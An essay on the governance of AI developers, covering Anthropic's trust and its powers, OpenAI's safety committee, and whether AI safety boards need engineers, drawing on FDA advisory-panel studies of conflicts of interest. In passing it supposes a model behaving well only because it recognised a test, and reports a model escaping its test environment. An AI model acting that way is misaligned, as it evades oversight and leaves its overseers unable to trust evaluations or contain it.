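Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the company pays them for their time, according to *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026). The table lists the four current trustees, with descriptions mostly from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

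| Trustee | Field | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; former managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | Chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2006 to 2014; Nobel laureate |
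| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | Harvard professor; member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government |

Shah is the only one of the original five still on the trust. The fifth seat was empty in late October 2026.

Bernanke joined Anthropic's trust in July 2026. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that he had studied how economies react to disruption and then steered the largest one through a crisis. She expected his judgement to help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) did not mention any experience with AI systems.

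Stubbs joined the trust in October. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which few scientists had expected. Amodei praised him for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Shah pointed to Stubbs's experience leading large scientific projects. Stubbs uses AI in his research every day and has written about how hard it is to reproduce results when a model can give different answers to the same question.

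As Harvard's adviser on generative AI, he had helped one of its faculties get access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), Harvard announced that he was leaving that role less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment. Having been a customer is a weak reason to doubt his judgement of Anthropic. The conflict of interest is clearer at Harvard, where he still sits on a faculty committee on generative AI and might have to discuss Anthropic's competitors.

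Cuéllar's departure raises a more serious question because he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026, after about seven months as a trustee. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work on the trust. But a rule against owning shares does not stop a trustee from hoping for a senior post, and a waiting period before trustees could join the company would reduce that temptation.

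Anthropic gets advice on defence from a separate group, the National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which it set up in August 2025. Its members, including the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, come mainly from Congress and senior posts in defence, intelligence and nuclear security. The council has no part in electing Anthropic's directors.

### How much power the trust has

The trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, a majority, but it had chosen only three of the six in office in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, explains that Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May and that the trustees had not replaced him. Ordinary shareholders had elected Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. If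 the board had split evenly, Dario Amodei would normally have had the deciding vote. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the empty seat.

The trustees' powers beyond electing and removing directors are also unclear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. According to loops, one of these is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. With notice, the trustees could ask their directors to vote against a plan, but this would be slower and less certain than a veto.

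The agreement that governs the trust would settle the matter, but Anthropic had not published it as of October 2026. Loops also points to a separate voting agreement that might commit the trustees to electing directors in a particular way. The post makes clear that this is speculation, which publishing both documents would resolve.

A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust against the trustees' wishes. Anthropic disclosed this in 2023 and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. It defended the provision as a sensible precaution for what it called an experiment. A trust that nobody could amend would also be dangerous, because companies make mistakes in designing new institutions. But the trustees are there to resist shareholders when profit and safety conflict, and the shareholders' power to change the trust leaves them weakest when nearly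 all shareholders oppose them.

Anthropic's plans to go public strengthen the founders' position. Under the October 2026 filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. It would lose that share after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the company. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

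Kahn reports that other critics have the opposite worry, that the founders and the trust together would leave public shareholders with little say over the company's direction. That is a fair description of the plan, but limiting shareholders' control is largely its purpose, and investors who dislike it can choose not to buy shares.

Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The control held by a trust meant to be independent of management has therefore given a senior manager a larger role in choosing directors, though the trustees still decide whom to elect to their own seats.

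### What each kind of member can check

The two bodies need different skills because they do different jobs. OpenAI's committee supervises tests of particular models. Suppose staff report that a new model refused every request for help with a biological weapon. Kolter could ask how hard the testers tried to trick it, and Christiano could ask whether the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Seligman, as a lawyer, could ask whether OpenAI had kept its promises to regulators, but she would probably need someone else to tell her whether the test was any good.

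The trustees choose directors and advise the company's leaders on major decisions. They do not normally review tests, so a good judge of people could do much of the job without being able to evaluate a model. Stubbs may be more useful on technical questions than his title suggests, since a scientist who worries about models giving inconsistent answers would know not to trust a safety test run only once.

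Even so, the trust has lost expertise in AI safety since 2023, when Christiano was a member. Anthropic listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise at the time, but none of the four current trustees specialises in it. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees could make up for this by electing directors with that expertise, but it isn't clear that they have. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's industry has long and relevant experience of testing dangerous products before sale, but neither man is an AI researcher.

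Board members need other strengths to handle commercial pressure. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. The offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider such doubts. They might still accept that much money, but refusing is easier if the people who can replace them own no shares.

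Bernanke is a plausible choice for that position. He already has an established reputation and career, and he ran a central bank through a financial crisis. His resignation would be news around the world, which gives Anthropic a reason to listen to him. But a famous trustee can also lend the company credibility without changing anything it does, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is happening.

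Specialists can also resist commercial pressure. Christiano proposed slower development, among other measures, before he had attended a meeting, and he could find other work if OpenAI ignored him. The well-being council's members were specialists, and their opposition to the erotic mode is the clearest public case at either company of appointed experts objecting to a particular launch.

The trust's best-documented decisions are its choices of directors. It elected Narasimhan, Liddell and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but Anthropic has not described a case in which the trustees, or directors they had chosen, overruled management on safety. Stan notes that the company once held back a model after the model escaped from its test environment, but does not attribute the decision to the trust. Managers may have made it alone or under pressure from trustees.

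Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". OpenAI's directors faced a version of that test in 2023, when they dismissed Altman. They had full legal authority to remove him, but he returned within days and new directors replaced the old ones. The dispute was about his leadership rather than a particular model. No similar confrontation between Anthropic's trustees and its managers has become public.

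## Should technical maturity decide who gets a seat?

Readiness levels rate a design and maturity levels rate an organisation, so neither reveals much about a candidate for an AI safety advisory board. A government or company that wanted to choose advisers mainly by technical maturity would therefore have to rely on the candidates' own engineering experience. This is a more serious test, and there are good arguments for making it decisive.

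### The case for choosing engineers

Most of what a board knows about an unreleased model comes from the company that built it. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 95% of a set of medical questions correctly. An engineer would ask whether the questions were in the training data, who graded the answers, and how many versions of the test the company ran before reporting this one. Members who do not know to ask these questions have to take the figure on trust, and a board made up entirely of such members would make the company look more credible without having checked anything.

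*Atomist or Holist?* (2022), a paper on disputes between data scientists and the humanities scholars who criticise their work, says it is fair to ask whether reviewers from philosophy, law or sociology have the expertise to judge a technical product accurately. It argues that critics should separate a technology's features from how organisations use it. This distinction affects what reviewers should advise. If a hiring system rejects qualified women because of its training data, the developer may be able to retrain it, but if an employer uses a sound system to fill a job that nobody tested it on, the employer has to change how it uses the system.

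Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. A lawyer who learned in 2023 how chatbots answer single questions would have learned little about agents, which carry out long tasks using other software. Members who work with models every day keep up through their jobs, but the others need teaching, and a board like Axon's, with two official meetings a year, has little time for that.

An engineer is more likely to notice when advice cannot work. A board without one might tell a developer to delete a person's data from a trained model, as if the data were stored in a file. Removing that person's influence from the model is much harder than deleting a file, and impractical advice gives a company an excuse to ignore the board's other recommendations.

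*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that if a single large project is set up to build artificial general intelligence, technical experts should be full members of its board and make binding recommendations. It contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Four physicists advised that project's Interim Committee, but they were not full members and the committee could disregard them. A better model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a US agency whose members must by law be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety" with demonstrated competence for the work. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's approval, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

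The precedent is not entirely clear. The law on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, does not set a level of qualification for its five commissioners. The safety board requires expertise in safety, which someone can have without having built a reactor.

### Harms that appear in use

A diagnostic program can perform as its engineers predicted and still harm patients if busy doctors stop checking its answers. A nurse who has seen earlier systems introduced on a ward would probably expect this sooner than a programmer would. Many of the harms that concern AI safety boards are like this, and recognising them takes expertise in the field where the system is used.

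The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chooses many of its advisers on this basis. It asks panels of outside experts for advice, often on whether to approve a particular drug. The Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) lists the fields that the two panels reviewing opioid painkillers draw on, including anaesthesiology, epidemiology, statistics, drug abuse and risk communication, but not drug development.

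A panel of distinguished specialists can still lack the expertise a question requires. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) describes an FDA meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the only one on the committee had a conflict of interest.

A defender of technical criteria can reply that engineers could call in a nurse or a cardiologist when they need one, but somebody has to realise which expert is missing. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar practice at the FDA, where temporary voting members join particular meetings because of their expertise. Identifying the missing expert is easier for a meeting about the heart than for a chatbot that gives medical, legal and financial advice.

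A board can also recruit both kinds of expert from the start. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025) describes the advisory board of a project that wrote a guide to the EU's AI Act. Twelve members commented in the first round and 23 in the second. Computer scientists and machine-learning specialists checked technical accuracy and explained what developers need, policy advisers dealt with compliance, and other members knew about disability justice or feminist data science. The project shows how members can divide the work, but without an all-engineer board for comparison, it doesn't show whether mixing expertise improved the guide.

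### A worked example

This example uses invented figures. An engineer spots a technical flaw with probability 0.8 and a harm that arises in use with probability 0.2. For a domain expert, these probabilities are reversed. Each board has three members, whose mistakes are independent, and catches a problem if at least one member spots it.

A board of three engineers misses a problem only if all three miss it. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, for a technical flaw and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, for a harm in use. The same method gives the other rows.

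| Board | Technical flaws missed | Harms in use missed |
|---|---|---|
| Three engineers | 0.8% | 51.2% |
| Two engineers, one domain expert | 3.2% | 12.8% |
| One engineer, two domain experts | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| Three domain experts | 51.2% | 0.8% |

Replacing one of the three engineers with a domain expert raises the share of technical flaws the board misses by 2.4 percentage points and cuts the share of harms in use it misses by 38.4 points. The second change is 16 times as large as the first, so the all-engineer board misses fewer problems overall only if technical flaws outnumber harms in use by more than 16 to 1. If the two are equally common, the all-engineer board misses 26% of problems and the mixed board misses 8%.

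The threshold depends on the invented figures, and would fall to about 76% if each engineer could spot half of all harms in use. The example also treats every problem as equally serious. A board that mainly feared one rare technical failure that could kill a great many people might reasonably accept missing more harms of other kinds.

How the board treats a warning from only one member matters even more. If the board acts only when two of its three members have each spotted the problem independently, the domain expert on the mixed board will often be outnumbered, and the threshold falls from 94% to 50%. A company that appoints one nurse to a board of engineers therefore gains much less if the board decides everything by majority vote and the nurse cannot persuade anyone.

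### When engineers miss the same things

Engineers who took similar courses and use the same tests are unlikely to make mistakes independently. Suppose that in half of cases the engineers on a board think so alike that if one misses a problem, they all do, and that in the other half their mistakes are independent.

Three engineers now miss 10.4% of technical flaws (the average of 20% and 0.8%) and 65.6% of harms in use. Two engineers and a domain expert miss 9.6% of technical flaws and 14.4% of harms in use. The mixed board is now better even at finding technical flaws, although the domain expert spots only one in five of them. A weak but independent reviewer can add more than a third reviewer who often thinks like the other two. With these figures, the mixed board finds more technical flaws once the engineers think alike in more than 37.5% of cases.

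The domain expert's independence is also an assumption. If all three members rely on the same briefing from the developer, they may all miss whatever it leaves out.

One reply is that a board can choose engineers with different specialties. A security specialist, a statistician and someone who studies the inside of neural networks would look for different faults. This would help the board find technical flaws, but would probably help less with harms on a hospital ward. A mix of professions also doesn't guarantee a mix of backgrounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk. About 79% of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe, and fewer than 1% were from Africa.

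Advocates of mixed groups sometimes cite a 2004 theorem by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page, which became known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability". It concerns people searching for the highest-scoring of many possible solutions. Each person starts from some solution, moves to one that scores at least as high, and stops when unable to improve on it. In a group, another member then continues from there, and the search ends when nobody can improve the result.

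The theorem has three main assumptions:

- No solver always finds the best solution alone.
- For every solution except the best, someone in the pool of candidates can improve on it.
- One type of solver has the highest average score.

Under these conditions, a large enough group chosen at random does better than an equally large group of the highest scorers from an even larger pool. In the proof, a big enough pool contains many copies of the best type of solver, so the top scorers are all identical and get stuck in the same places. For each of those places, the random group includes someone who can get past it.

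The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the Hong-Page theorem was mathematically trivial and did not support the claims people made for it. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) sides with Thompson and disputes Page's reply to her. It objects that the copies and random selection in the theorem have nothing to do with diversity or ability, and gives counterexamples that arise when some of the assumptions are dropped. It also derives a theorem with the opposite slogan, "Ability trumps diversity", from assumptions it considers fairer.

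The critics are right that the theorem can't settle who should sit on a safety board, because the result depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the best solvers are copies of one another, which real engineers are not. Its solvers also never make a solution worse, so the theorem doesn't support appointing people who know nothing relevant. And they all score solutions the same way, whereas board members can disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

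### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Such disagreements are common in AI safety. Schuett and colleagues call setting risk thresholds extremely difficult, and ask, "What level of risk is acceptable? How fair is fair enough?" For example, a hospital system might save 100 patients a year by sending them to the right ward sooner, but cause five deaths that would not otherwise have happened, mostly among people who speak little English. Engineers can estimate those numbers and perhaps improve them, but they can't determine from their training whether the hospital should accept those deaths to save the other patients. Axon's advisers all considered the same Taser drone with the same safeguards, and still split eight to four.

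The EU has met this problem in its technical standards for AI. Lawmakers left the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to resolve some questions about values, such as how to deal with bias. *Standardised bias?* reports that some commentators see a dilemma here. The bodies can either answer the questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek agreement among people with conflicting interests, which may be impossible.

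*Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the joint committee on AI standards. Business interests accounted for 55% of them, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). The committee writes standards and is not an advisory board, but its make-up shows who can end up making value judgements when officials treat those judgements as technical work.

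ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in the EU's forum, where 36 of the 174 members, about a fifth, represent registered non-profits. ECNL promotes civil society's role in policy and has a member on the forum, so it has an interest in the matter. The 2026 study of US state committees on AI also found that industry had the most central role. None of these sources tested whether a different membership would have given different advice.

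Defenders of technical boards can reply that philosophers and campaigners have no more right than engineers to decide what risks the public should bear, since voters chose none of them. On this view, the board should report the facts and leave that decision to a minister or legislature.

That is a reasonable division for a government's board. It works less well in a company, where the judgement would go back to executives whose pay may depend on the product. It also requires the board to report facts without making value judgements, which is often difficult. Members who call a risk "low" have compared it with a level they consider acceptable, and members who choose which harms to measure have decided which ones deserve attention.

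### Experts with ties to the companies

The people with the most experience of building advanced AI often work for the companies that a board would have to criticise. In the 2026 survey of AI risk specialists, by contrast, only 4% of those who gave their type of employer worked for a leading AI developer, and 45% worked at universities. But someone can know about AI's risks without having built a leading model, and university researchers can also have conflicts of interest.

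*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) looked for financial links between large technology companies and computer science professors who worked on AI. It found links for 125 professors and none for 23, and could not classify the other 119. The count included any past funding or employment, so it overstates how many had a current conflict of interest. The paper also predates the chatbot boom.

Former employees are another source of expertise. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. They include Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, who testified at a hearing on insiders' perspectives. Such people know how a company works and no longer depend on it for a salary, although they may still own its shares or bear a grudge.

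AI boards rarely publish how each member voted, so the best evidence on whether financial ties matter comes from the FDA's drug panels.

Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest. Conflicts had a weak effect on votes. In the 23 contested votes where someone had a conflict, members with one were 10% more likely than their colleagues to support the drug. Excluding members with conflicts would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed any outcome.

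Oddly, the effect was clearest for members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker. Only 11 meetings in the sample could be used to test ties to the maker itself, too few to detect a modest bias. Lurie and colleagues suggest that members with ties to any drug company may have a generally favourable view of the industry.

They also recall a more dramatic case from 2005, outside their sample, when a panel considered the risks of three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

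A larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), compared different kinds of financial tie using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. Members with ties only to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members without ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, those ratios would mean chances of about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no significant bias.

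Pham-Kanter concluded that "not all ties are alike" and warned in Relias Media that simply counting ties to companies would lose "some good along with the bad". If the same pattern holds in AI, an academic who has tested models for several rival companies may be a safer choice than one who has advised a single company for years.

### What exclusion costs

Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest can also make a panel less expert. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), which the FDA commissioned, scored 124 members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members who needed a waiver for a conflict scored 0.40 on average, and the others scored 0.31. The study attributes this difference to a "shared pool" of experts whom both the government and the industry want.

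Ackerley and colleagues then looked for replacements for 17 of the members with waivers. They found 70 people with suitable scores, but many of them would probably have needed waivers too, and the researchers did not ask any of them whether they would serve. The score measures general scientific output, which varies between fields and may not reflect how much someone knows about a particular drug.

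Lurie and colleagues were more hopeful. In seven of the 16 committees they studied, conflicts occurred in 20% of appearances or less, which suggested to them that an agency that made the effort could find independent experts.

Congress created a rough test of this question in 2007 when it capped the number of experts with conflicts of interest on FDA advisory panels, a cap it removed in 2012. The former FDA official Susan Wood and colleagues defended the cap, arguing that panels "top-heavy" with industry ties might dismiss evidence of risks (Medical Xpress, 2013). In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that after Congress effectively excluded people with conflicts, members' average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval unexpectedly rose. They found stronger evidence that votes depended on members' characteristics, such as expertise, than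 on their financial ties.

Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They estimate each member's skill and bias separately, and find that members with industry ties tend to be more skilled and to vote for the drug more often. In their model, removing the ties would change the votes only slightly.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts of interest are linked to members' votes. A vote for a drug doesn't show that a conflict swayed the member, since the vote may be correct. A panel that voted for fewer drugs would not necessarily be better, because patients can die from lack of a good drug as well as from taking a bad one.

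Replacing scientists with lay members does not remove industry ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes. A government that gave AI board seats to patient groups or digital rights groups would still have to ask who funds those groups.

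### How far drug panels resemble AI boards

Drug panels and AI boards both rely on a small pool of experts whom companies also want to hire. Both mostly advise on products that could make those companies a lot of money. They are most alike when an AI board reviews a particular model, as OpenAI's safety committee does.

A drug panel usually has a narrower question and better evidence than an AI board. It may use clinical trial results to vote on whether one drug is safe enough for one use. The homeland security board of 2024 discussed AI in 16 sectors, so it would be hard to tell which of its recommendations favoured Nvidia or Microsoft, or by how much.

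The financial ties also differ in size. Among the FDA members with waivers in the 2007 study, the median conflict was worth $14,500. In the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. The chief executive and many senior engineers at an AI developer have far more at stake. The drug studies may therefore understate the bias of a board member who works for a developer.

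The FDA reviews such ties more openly than most AI boards do. Members disclose their interests on a standard form before each meeting. The agency must publish any waiver for a financial conflict, with reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting, and it publishes transcripts afterwards. Industry may have a representative on a panel, but without a vote. For the 17 opioid panel meetings that GAO reviewed, held between June 2018 and May 2025, the FDA issued 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver, for a member who owned shares in two competing firms. GAO still criticised the FDA for not publishing how it decides what counts as a financial conflict.

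The FDA also usually follows its drug panels' advice. Its decisions matched their votes in 86% of cases between 2010 and 2021, according to AJMC, a journal on managed health care. It declined to approve 67% of the drugs that received a negative vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval. But the FDA can consult panels less often, and the share of new drugs that went to one fell from about half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

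### Middle positions

A board could set a technical minimum for only some of its seats. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that each of the panel's working groups have a vice-chair with significant technical knowledge. One such person may be too few. In the worked example, a board of one engineer and two domain experts misses 12.8% of technical flaws, while a board of two engineers and one domain expert misses 3.2%. A lone engineer also has no colleague on the board who can easily correct a technical mistake.

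A minimum technical requirement could apply to every member if it were low enough. *Atomist or Holist?* proposes accrediting ethics reviewers, for example through an internship of a fixed minimum length in industry or in a computer science or statistics department. Reviewers would understand data scientists better and make fewer technical errors. But an internship at an AI company could create a tie that a board should avoid, and a working nurse or community organiser may not have months to spare. A short course on how developers test models would exclude fewer people, and nurses could teach a similar course to engineers.

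A mixed board could instead have technical staff. Schuett and colleagues suggest inviting a member of the company's safety team to help a board interpret an outside audit, and report that Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee regularly invites engineers to its working groups. This lets the appointing body choose members for their judgement and independence, but company engineers may be explaining their own work. A board with its own budget could hire independent testers such as METR or Redwood Research, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* names among American safety research organisations. Someone on the board would still need to know what to ask the testers, and nothing would oblige the board to follow their advice.

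The remaining option is to have one panel for facts and another for values. The EU comes close to this with its scientific panel and its advisory forum, but the AI Act does not divide the work cleanly. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the forum must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, yet its job includes providing "technical expertise" and its members need "recognised expertise in the field of AI". A patients' group that knew a lot about hospitals but little about AI could have trouble qualifying for the body that is supposed to represent affected people.

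Separation can also give one group power over the other's findings. Governments approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, and Tucker and colleagues consider this the most serious problem with that panel's independence. If a values panel could edit a scientific report on AI, it might soften an estimate because it disliked the policy that would follow. Letting the scientists publish their estimate and having the values panel respond separately would be safer.

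Both panels would also have to be ready in time. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the advisory forum's members. ECNL complains that, as a result, officials worked on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI systems in the first half of 2026 without structured advice from civil society and other interested groups.
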